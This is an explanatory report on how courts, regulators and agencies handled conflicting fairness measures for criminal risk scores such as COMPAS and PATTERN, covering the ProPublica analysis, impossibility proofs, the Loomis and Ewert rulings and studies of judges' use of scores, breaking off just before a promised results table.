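# How courts, regulators, lenders and hiring platforms chose among conflicting fairness measures after the COMPAS controversy

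## The dispute over COMPAS scores and why its two fairness tests conflict

Courts, employers, lenders and welfare agencies use statistical scores to predict what people will do, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again or a borrower will repay. A fairness measure is a numerical test of whether such a score works the same way for different groups, such as Black and white defendants or male and female applicants. Researchers have proposed many of these measures, and a score can pass one while failing another. The best-known example is COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. In 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed the score, replied that it was unbiased. The two sides applied different measures to much the same figures, and within months researchers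 proved that a score that satisfies one of these measures will fail the other, except in a few special cases.

### What COMPAS is and who uses it

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, which became part of equivant in 2017, sells it to courts and corrections agencies. A defendant answers a questionnaire, often when booked into jail, and the software turns the answers into scores on a set of scales. The two most widely used scales predict any new offence ("risk of recidivism") and a new violent offence. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Race is not an input. The questionnaire has 137 items, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of them concern a person's needs and are not used to predict risk.

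COMPAS was meant to help a corrections department place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment, according to *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 Wisconsin case on its use at sentencing (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Fairness*). Its use has spread well beyond that. An undated table from the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs lists COMPAS as the statewide standard for prison, probation, parole and release in Michigan, Wisconsin and Wyoming. New Mexico uses it in prisons and probation, New York in probation, South Carolina in parole and Washington DC in its jails, while some localities in California and Louisiana use a pretrial version. According to equivant's *Let's Connect the Dots*, the company has more than 100 supervision, inmate classification and risk assessment systems in use, including those of corrections departments in seven states.

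### Two readings of the Broward County data

Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters tested the scores. Through a public records request, they obtained two years of scores for 18,610 people and kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and when they checked 400 random cases, 3.75% contained errors. They defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. To count wrong predictions, they used the 7,214 people with a full two years of follow-up and treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. They took that cut-off from Northpointe's guide, which states that medium and high scores draw more interest from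 supervision agencies than low ones.

The result is a two-by-two table for each group that counts defendants by whether they were flagged and whether they were arrested again. For a given cut-off, all the measures at issue come from these four counts. In *Predicting Crime*, Downey walks readers through a replication using the public file.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
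| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs, here a new arrest. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome who were flagged, here with a medium or high score. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome who were not flagged. A score has equal error rates, also called error rate balance or equalized odds in the technical literature, when both rates are the same in every group. COMPAS did not meet this condition. Among defendants with no new arrest, it flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants,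 so the FPR was nearly twice as high for Black defendants. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low.

Northpointe used the same table to compare the groups' positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. A score has predictive parity at a given cut-off if the PPV is the same in each group. For COMPAS it was 63% and 59%, close enough for the company to call the score equally predictive. According to ProPublica's published response, Northpointe described the unequal error rates as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. It also argued that the error rates were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice. This argument has some merit, because a judge at a bail hearing knows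 a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. The judge can therefore use a figure about people with a given score, but cannot identify in advance the people who will never reoffend.

ProPublica's own response confused two error rates. It stated that 45% of higher-risk Black defendants had been misclassified, against 23% of white ones. Those figures are false positive rates, the share of defendants with no new arrest who had received a higher-risk score. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, 37% of Black and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so a higher-risk score was wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

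Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended the scores in a September 2016 academic paper, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They tested for calibration, which requires that people with the same score be arrested again equally often, whatever their race. In a slightly smaller dataset of 5,278 people, they found new arrests among 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants rated low, 53% and 56% of those rated medium, and 73% and 75% of those rated high. Adding race to a statistical model that already contained the COMPAS score did not significantly improve the prediction. They concluded that a given score meant roughly the same risk for both groups. The rates differed more for violent offences, where 38% of white and 47% of Black defendants rated high had a new violent arrest, but the difference by race was not significant once the model included the score.

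Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. That is a fair complaint, but it applies to Broward County's use of the scales as much as to the journalists' study. Flores and colleagues further argued that combining medium and high scores forced a yes-or-no prediction onto a three-level scale. When they counted only high scores as a flag, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap shrank in percentage points, but the ratio between the two rates grew, so the choice of cut-off does not explain the disparity.

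A score can be calibrated without satisfying predictive parity, although the two measures are closely related and much of the public argument treated them as one. Suppose that, in both groups, half of the people who score 6 and four-fifths of those who score 9 are arrested again. The score is then calibrated at those two levels. But if most of the flagged people in one group score 6 and most of those in the other score 9, the PPV will be higher in the second group. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and had predictive parity at the journalists' cut-off and all higher ones, but had unequal error rates at every cut-off.

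Each side had a moral argument as well as a statistic. If scores lacked calibration, a judge who knew this would have reason to treat a Black and a white defendant with the same score differently, which a common scale should prevent. Unequal false positive rates mean that people who will not reoffend get higher scores in one group than in the other, though they have done nothing as individuals to warrant it. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. Long (2020) disputes the second claim, arguing in *Fairness in machine learning* that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness, which would mean there is no trade-off.

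### Why a score cannot pass both tests

Chouldechova showed the conflict with one equation. Let p be a group's base rate. Then

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR).

The equation follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the score correctly flags pN(1−FNR) of them. A share PPV of all flags are correct, so there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1−p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate. The equation holds for any yes-or-no prediction, however it was made. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their false positive rates have to differ.

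In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a score has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.7 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 in both groups.

| | Group with base rate 50% | Group with base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| All flagged people (PPV 0.7) | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 150 | 90 |
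| People with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 12.9% |

In both groups, 70% of the people the score flags are later arrested again, and the score flags 70% of those who are. Yet among people who are not arrested again, those in the first group are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the second.

An agency cannot equalise all three measures, so it has to choose which one to give up. It could keep the PPV at 0.7 and lower the first group's false positive rate to 12.9%, but it would then catch only 150 of that group's 500 future arrests instead of 350. It could equalise false negative rates and accept the false positive gap, as in the table. Or it could equalise both error rates and give up predictive parity. If both rates were 30% in each group, a flag would be right 70% of the time in the first group and 50% of the time in the second.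 Chouldechova tested the first option on the COMPAS data and found that it would mean missing about 70% of Black defendants with a new arrest, up from 28%. She thought the third option preferable in at least some cases. One way to pursue it is to set different score thresholds for different groups, known as group-specific cut-offs.

The equation also explains the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates. With the Broward County counts, its three terms are 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants. The first term, the odds of a new arrest, is about 1.6 times as large for Black defendants, so their false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times that of white defendants even if the two groups had identical PPVs and false negative rates. The actual ratio was 1.9, because at this cut-off COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants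 who were rearrested than of the white defendants who were.

The effect of the gap in false positive rates depends on the decision attached to the score. Chouldechova considered a rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty in a range and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants with no new arrest, the average penalties of the two groups then differ by the width of the range multiplied by the gap. With a range twelve months wide and the COMPAS figures, the Black defendants among them would serve about two and a half months more on average than the white defendants. Differences in criminal history do not fully explain the gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge.

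That argument concerns a single cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for the scores themselves. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within each group, in a strict sense: of the people given a score of 0.4, 40% have the outcome, in each group separately.
- Among people without the outcome, the average score is the same in both groups.
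- Among people with the outcome, the average score is the same in both groups.

The second and third conditions extend the idea of equal error rates to scores that have no cut-off. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the two groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly, giving everyone a correct 0 or 1.

The core of the proof starts from strict calibration, which makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Then p = (1−p)x + py, or p(1−y) = (1−p)x. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Unless prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1), only one value of p solves the equation for given x and y, so the groups must have equal base rates. If they do, all three conditions can always be met by giving everyone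 the same score, though this is useless.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can approximately satisfy all three conditions only when the situation approximates one of the two exceptions. The theorem covers any method of assigning probabilities, including human judgment, so replacing the software with a judge would not resolve the conflict.

Readers drew different lessons from these findings. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* presented them as the most far-reaching critique yet of such scores. Kleinberg and colleagues had expressly declined to recommend how to handle the conflict. The mathematics supports their restraint, since it shows that at least one measure must fail but not which failure matters more. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2016), writing in the *Washington Post*, likewise traced the dispute to an ethical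 question about what fairness means.

All of these calculations treat a new arrest as if it were a new offence. Chouldechova cited FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people in the "no new arrest" rows probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, the measured base rates differ for reasons unrelated to conduct, and a score calibrated to arrests may not be calibrated to crime. Neither side can determine the size of this effect from its numbers.

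### Equal selection rates and the law of discrimination

A third measure, equal selection rates (called statistical parity in the technical literature), does not depend on later outcomes. A group's selection rate is the share of its members that an institution hires, approves or passes on to the next stage, and the measure requires this rate to be the same for every group. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a low COMPAS score counts as the favourable result, the selection rate was 41% for Black defendants and 65% for white defendants, which gives Black defendants an impact ratio of 0.63.

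Equal selection rates also conflict with the other measures. In the worked example, the score flags 50% of one group and 30% of the other. If both error rates are 30% for each group, it flags 50% and 42%. When base rates differ, a score with equal error rates flags both groups equally often only if it is no better than chance. Chouldechova thought equal selection rates were well suited to jobs and university admissions, where law or policy may call for them, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

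Even so, racial differences in scores can affect who goes to jail. In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compared more than ten thousand Broward County court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. After the change, judges were much less likely to confine people with low scores, and much more likely to confine people with high scores, than they had been to confine comparable people before. Confinement fell overall for both races, but the gap between them widened, which the researchers attribute to the difference in scores. People who care most about the number in jail and people who care most about racial disparity could reach opposite judgments of this result, and comparing error rates would not resolve their disagreement.

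American institutions mostly approached these questions through two older legal ideas, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Using race to calculate a score may count as disparate treatment, and so may setting different cut-offs for different groups, even when the purpose is to close a gap. Disparate impact concerns a neutral practice that harms one group more than another, whatever the intent. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) traces the disparate-impact doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about job requirements that screened out Black applicants without predicting who would do the job well. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991.

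A disparate-impact case has three steps:

1. The person suing identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes a substantial difference between groups. A bare statistical imbalance is not enough. In hiring, federal regulations generally look for a selection rate below 80% of the most selected group's.
2. The defendant must then justify the practice. An employer has to show that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
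3. If the defendant succeeds, the person suing can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need.

The Congressional Research Service illustrates this with a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall, which excludes far more women than men. The employer may argue that workers have to reach the top shelves, and applicants may reply that shorter workers could use step stools. For a predictive score, the equivalent of the step stool is another model that meets the same business need with a smaller gap between groups.

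Neither test in the COMPAS dispute is one of these steps. The first step usually depends on selection rates. Evidence that a score predicts equally well in both groups would help a defendant at the second. Error rates have no fixed place, although a lawyer might argue from them at any step. Legal scholars have tried to match fairness measures to legal categories. Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* puts rules about a score's inputs under disparate treatment. It puts equal selection rates, predictive parity and equal error rates under disparate impact, which therefore covers both Northpointe's test and its critics' test.

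Courts and agencies have applied disparate impact doctrine to employment, lending and housing, but a constitutional claim requires intentional discrimination. A criminal defendant who challenges a risk score on equal protection grounds therefore cannot rely on unequal false positive rates alone. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority, and in June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion challenging the doctrine in employment law (Zheliabovskii, 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*). The opinion is advisory and does not change the statute or existing case law, according to Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional*.

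An institution can choose among the measures openly by adopting one as its test or by ranking its aims, such as seeking the most accurate model first and the smallest gap between groups second. It can also choose by setting a cut-off. Flores and colleagues calculated that flagging only high COMPAS scores in Broward County, instead of medium and high ones, cuts the false positive rate among Black defendants from 42% to 14% but raises their false negative rate from 28% to 62%. Whoever sets the cut-off therefore decides how to weigh needless detention against missed reoffending. An institution can also choose by default. A county that buys a calibrated score for groups with different base rates, and never asks about error rates, has accepted unequal error rates for those groups.

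## What courts required of risk scores

The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) about seven weeks after ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS, and the justices cited that analysis. The defendant had asked whether a sentencing judge could use COMPAS at all, and the court allowed it, with limits and written warnings. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada found that the federal prison service had broken the law by using risk tools without checking that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. That ruling came closer to setting a statistical test of fairness, but neither court decided which test a score should pass.

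### The challenge to COMPAS in Wisconsin

Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences, alleging that he drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The presentence report, which gives the judge background on the offender, included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender is locked up. The judge nevertheless cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

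Loomis sought a new hearing under the constitutional right to due process, which guarantees fair procedure. He argued that the secret formula kept him from checking the score, that the score denied him a sentence based on his individual circumstances, and that it improperly used his gender. He made no equal protection claim, so the court did not rule on whether differences in scores between groups amounted to discrimination.

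Loomis's first claim relied on a defendant's right to be sentenced on accurate information. He argued that he could not test the score because Northpointe treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret. The court replied that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers, including his 12 previous arrests, and he could dispute any answer or argue that other evidence contradicted the score. A defendant can therefore correct a wrong arrest count, but he has no protection if the formula gives a correct count too much weight. Loomis's expert witness had testified that judges did not know which state's population the software compared defendants with.

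The research on COMPAS's accuracy was mixed. New York officials had found it satisfactory. A 2007 study for California's prison agency found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, while a 2010 study found that the general scale met the conventional standard for accuracy but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had adopted COMPAS in 2012 but had not completed its own validation study. The court also cited ProPublica's finding on error rates and noted that Northpointe disputed it. The justices wrote in a footnote that they were "not in a position to evaluate or opine on" the reliability of any of this research.

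Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. Yet the court had refused, without explanation, to let Northpointe, the tool's developer, file a brief.

Loomis's second claim was that COMPAS describes groups rather than individuals. A score reflects how people with similar histories have behaved, and Northpointe's guide states that it does not predict what an individual will do. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision would score medium or high for risk of violence even if they had never committed a violent offence. The court agreed that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due process problem. But it relied on the judge's discretion, holding that a judge who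 weighs the score with other factors has more information for reaching an individual sentence. All the fairness measures in the COMPAS dispute also describe groups, so the objection would apply even to a score that satisfied one of them.

### Gender and the argument from accuracy

Loomis argued that COMPAS counted gender as a risk factor. The state replied that the software assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with a reference group of the same gender. The court did not settle this dispute. Both sides accepted that men reoffend more often on average, and the court reasoned that a tool that does not account for this difference will misclassify both men and women. It therefore held that using gender "promotes accuracy", which benefits defendants as well as the justice system. It added that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender in sentencing him.

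This reasoning resembles an argument for calibration. Suppose a checklist that omits gender gives the same score to 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women reoffend. The overall rate of 40% overstates the women's risk and understates the men's. This gap between groups with the same score is called differential prediction, and adding gender to the formula can correct it. The court did not discuss the usual drawback, which is a higher false positive rate for the group with the higher base rate, here men.

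However, the argument works only if Loomis was right about how COMPAS operated. If it instead ranked women against women and men against men, a score of 9 would mean "high for a woman" or "high for a man". Because women reoffend less, women who scored 9 would probably reoffend at a lower rate than men who scored 9, so the score would not be calibrated. Ranking within each gender would tend to give men and women high scores equally often, which is closer to equal selection rates. The court approved both possible uses of gender for the same reason, although calibration supports only the one Loomis described.

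The court also did not ask for evidence that a given score meant the same risk for men and women in Wisconsin, or for Black and white defendants. It did not explain whether accuracy could justify using race. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that defendants have a right not to be sentenced in reliance on race or gender. *Loomis* therefore supports accuracy as a goal, and the court may plausibly have meant calibration, but the ruling does not require a score to be calibrated.

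### Written warnings as a remedy

The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that all seven justices upheld the sentence. They allowed judges to use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, help assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and set the conditions of supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether to incarcerate someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in judging whether supervision would be safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

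Any presentence report that contains a COMPAS score must list these limits and give five warnings:

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk.
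- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and no study has yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The court expected these warnings to change with the evidence, so a Wisconsin study could remove or replace the fourth.

The third warning is the court's only response to the dispute over race, and it is hard to see how a judge should use it. It does not give the size of any disparity or mention the competing measures. If the score is calibrated by race, discounting a Black defendant's score would make the prediction less accurate. As Northpointe had argued, a judge also cannot act on unequal false positive rates in a single case. The warning may make judges more cautious about scores in general, but it does not include a way to correct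 a particular score.

The limits on use were also easy to satisfy in Loomis's own case. At sentencing, the judge cited the risk tools among the reasons for considering him an extremely high risk, but said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without them. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the score had received little or no weight. An appeal court can do little to test such a statement. Roggensack tried to sharpen the rule by saying that judges may consider a score but not rely on it. Abrahamson would have gone further and required judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the court failed to protect due process rights.

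Other state courts permitted the scores. Indiana's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that judges could use them to decide how an offender serves a sentence, but not to set its overall length. In *State v. Headley* (2019), Iowa's Supreme Court held that the scores offer relevant information that a sentencing judge may consider. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that judges in 28 states used risk tools at sentencing by that year, and that courts had placed little restriction on the proprietary ones.

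### Canada's duty to check for accuracy

Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, had used psychological and statistical tools in decisions about his security level, parole and temporary absences. He challenged five of them: a psychopathy checklist and four tools that assess the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested these tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert first complained in 2000. The service conceded that questions about the tools remained open and said it would seek an independent opinion, but never did.

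His case depended on a statute with no counterpart in *Loomis*. Section 24(1) of the Corrections and Conditional Release Act requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this was only a duty to keep good records, and that a statistical score cannot be accurate or inaccurate, only more or less predictive. The seven-justice majority rejected both arguments. They held that the duty here requires the service to take steps to rely on scores that predict risk strongly, not on those that predict it poorly. Two justices dissented on this point, reading the section as requiring only that the service record test scores correctly.

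The outcome depended on what Ewert had to prove. A lower court had ruled against him because he had not shown that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results for Indigenous prisoners. The Supreme Court of Canada asked instead whether the service had done enough to find out. The service had known of the concern since 2000. It had studied other tools for the same problem and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, but had done no such research on these five. The majority found further support in a section of the Act that requires the service to respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people, and held that treating all prisoners the same way is not always fair.

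To keep using the tools, the service had to at least study whether, and by how much, their accuracy varied with a prisoner's cultural background. Depending on the results, it might have to change how it used the tools or stop using them for Indigenous prisoners. This remedy is stronger than a warning because it requires the institution to produce the evidence that the Wisconsin judges lacked.

The majority did not specify what the research should measure, and their opinion refers to two different properties. A tool predicts strongly if people who reoffend tend to have higher scores than those who do not. It overestimates risk if Indigenous prisoners reoffend less often than others with the same scores, which is a failure of calibration. A tool can do both, since adding two points to every Indigenous prisoner's score would overstate their risk without changing how they rank against one another.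 The majority worried most about overestimation, which could lead to harsher custody and needless denials of parole. Calibration seems the measure closest to that concern, but the majority did not say how large a difference would be acceptable, and they did not discuss equal error rates.

All nine justices rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, because the missing research that won him his statutory claim also left him without the evidence these claims required. Under section 7 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects liberty and security of the person, he had to show that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the aim of predicting reoffending. His own expert thought cultural bias likely but could not say whether it was slight or severe. The equality claim under section 15 failed because no evidence showed that the tools overestimated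 Indigenous prisoners' risk.

The court's only remedy was a declaration that the service had broken the law. It did not overturn any decision about Ewert or restore the trial judge's order against using the tools on him. According to the law firm Nelligan Law, the Canadian Association of Elizabeth Fry Societies, an intervener in the case, objected that the court had left the research to the body that had failed to do it for years. A recommendation for 2019–2020, reprinted by Indigenous Watchdog, was that the service should explain publicly how it would address the ruling and hire independent experts to test every risk tool it used on Indigenous prisoners.

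Alberta's Court of Appeal also discussed the validity of the tools in *R v Wolfleg* (2018). The judgment in *R v Natomagan* cites the trial ruling in *Ewert v. Canada (Attorney General) et al* (2015), where the Federal Court of Canada remarked that a risk score sticks to an offender "like a branding".

### What judges did with the scores

Both rulings left the final decision to people, who may respond differently to the same score depending on the defendant. Stevenson and Doleac studied this in Virginia, which in July 2002 introduced a risk score statewide for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies. The state set a cut-off meant to identify the lowest-risk 25%, and recommended that judges give those below it an alternative to prison or jail, or at least a shorter term.

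A 2019 draft study tested whether recommending low-scoring defendants for an alternative to incarceration affected their sentences. It compared defendants just below the cut-off score with those just above it, who should be similar in other ways. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges thus paid attention to the score, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one. Most of these cases ended in guilty pleas, so the results reflect prosecutors' choices as well as judges'.

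Even a score that meant the same risk for every group would not have ensured the same punishment, because defendants with the same score received different sentences. Estimates in the 2023 appendix to Stevenson and Doleac's study imply that Black defendants received sentences about 27% longer than others with the same score. Accounting for the sentence recommended by state guidelines, the judge, and a second risk score that included race reduced the gap to about 13%. Among defendants with the same score, young defendants' sentences were about 25% shorter than older defendants', and women's were about 17% shorter than men's, although the Virginia score already included gender. Some of these differences may reflect facts that judges saw but that were missing from the data.

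Judges' discretion also protected some defendants. Youth raises the score because young people reoffend more, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. In the 2019 draft, introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the increase was 15 points. The draft found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities across the state, though disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the score. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. They conclude that strict adherence to the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

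Judges also had reason to be sceptical of the score. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it ranked the reoffender higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A more complex model that the researchers built, with many more inputs, was right 59% of the time.

Studies of bail decisions also show that the effect of a score depends on the judges who use it. Albright (2023) found that recommendations for lenient bail in Kentucky widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which giving judges the Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial score, had little overall effect on their decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations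 by overriding them. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses were weak predictors of misconduct.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) draws on the Virginia study to argue that removing bias from a risk score does not necessarily remove bias from the decisions people make using the score. Checking for bias in those decisions would take records of outcomes by group and by score, which neither *Loomis* nor *Ewert* required anyone to keep.

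## Equal meaning of a score in the federal prison risk tool

The First Step Act of 2018 gave the US Justice Department a duty much like the one *Ewert* found in Canadian law. The department had to develop a risk tool for the federal prisons, review it every year for accuracy and for racial and ethnic neutrality, and reduce any disparities "to the greatest extent possible". Neutrality can be measured in many ways, and the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, put calibration first in its *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), meaning that a given score should indicate the same risk of reoffending in every group. The tool did not meet that standard, and the federal prisons still use it.

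### What the score decides

The federal Bureau of Prisons has used the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN) since January 2020. It has four points scales, none of which uses race as an input. They predict general and violent reoffending separately for men and women. General reoffending means a return to federal custody or a new arrest within three years of release, excluding traffic offences other than drunk driving.

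Age and criminal history carry the most weight. For example, a 28-year-old man might have 10 to 12 criminal history points (a tally from federal sentencing), a high school diploma, no need for drug treatment, no history of violence or escape, and a clean record in prison. On the men's general scale he gets 28 points for his age and 32 for his criminal history, minus 2 for the diploma and 6 because he needs no drug treatment. His total of 52 is a medium score. Turning 30 would take off 7 points and completing four to ten programmes another 9, bringing him down to 36, a low score.

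PATTERN has four risk levels, but the line between low and medium matters most. On the men's general scale, it falls at 40 points. According to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards leaving prison early for every 30 days in good standing. Those rated minimum or low on both the general and the violent scale earn 15 days, provided their risk does not rise over two consecutive assessments. Over two years, the difference is about 120 days. Prisoners at medium or high risk also have to petition the warden before the Bureau of Prisons will apply their credits.

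The Bureau does not tie credits to the number of programmes a prisoner completes, so someone can earn them without attending any. The risk level therefore directly affects release dates, although the Bureau has been slow to apply the credits. GAO's *Actions Needed to Better Achieve Financial and Other Benefits of Moving Individuals* (2026) found that the Bureau had not applied all the earned time towards halfway houses and home confinement for 21,190 of the 29,934 people reviewed.

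### How the test works

Differential prediction, or failure of calibration, has a standard test. It comes from educational and employment testing, where the question is whether people with the same test score go on to earn the same grades or do equally well at work, whatever their group. The institute's consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, adapted it from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a professional code. For each scale they fit four logistic regressions, which are models that estimate the odds of an outcome:

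1. A model with group alone shows how far reoffending rates differ before scores come into it.
2. A model with the score alone shows whether higher scores go with more reoffending.
3. A model with both shows whether people with the same score reoffend at different rates in different groups.
4. A model that adds an interaction, meaning the score multiplied by the group, shows whether any such difference changes as scores rise.

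In symbols, the last model is

log odds of reoffending = a + b × score + c × group + d × (score × group),

where "group" is 1 for Black men, say, and 0 for white men. The third model leaves out the final term. If the tool is calibrated, c is zero in the third model, and both c and d are zero in the fourth. A negative c in the third model means that Black men reoffend less often than white men with the same score, so the tool overpredicts their risk relative to white men's. The consultants also convert the result into percentage points. They calculate each person's predicted probability twice, once as a member of each group, and average the difference.

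Flores and colleagues had used a version of the third model to defend COMPAS. In *Risk, Race, and Recidivism* (2016), Skeem and Lowenkamp applied the approach to the risk tool that federal probation officers use. They found no significant difference between Black and white offenders in a matched sample, but saw signs in an unmatched one that the tool overestimated white offenders' risk of arrest. The National Institute of Justice cited their study to explain why it prioritized differential prediction, which it described as "reflecting the current emphasis in the field". It added that "an unbiased tool should predict similarly across racial and ethnic groups", but that differences in how many people fall into each risk level, which it called differential impact, could exist without bias.

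The agency knew that it was choosing among incompatible measures. It cited Chouldechova's proof and quoted Goel and colleagues (2021), who wrote that differences in false positive rates often reveal "more about the underlying populations than about bias in the algorithm". The appeal to current practice is weak because it only describes what other researchers do. The claim about unbiased tools is stronger. If a Black prisoner and a white prisoner with the same score have different risks, the Bureau treats them unequally by recording those risks as the same.

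### The August 2024 results

The consultants tested PATTERN on 40,293 people who left federal prison in fiscal 2019, of whom 35,136 were men. All of them left before the Bureau began using the tool, so the consultants calculated their scores from old records. The men's general scale ranked risk well. It placed a reoffender above a non-reoffender about 78% of the time, compared with 58% for Virginia's score. The share of men who reoffended rose from 10% at the minimum risk level to 31% at low, 59% at medium and 78% at high.

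The table shows the men's general scale results by group, counting a medium or high rating as a flag. The last column shows the result of the third regression.

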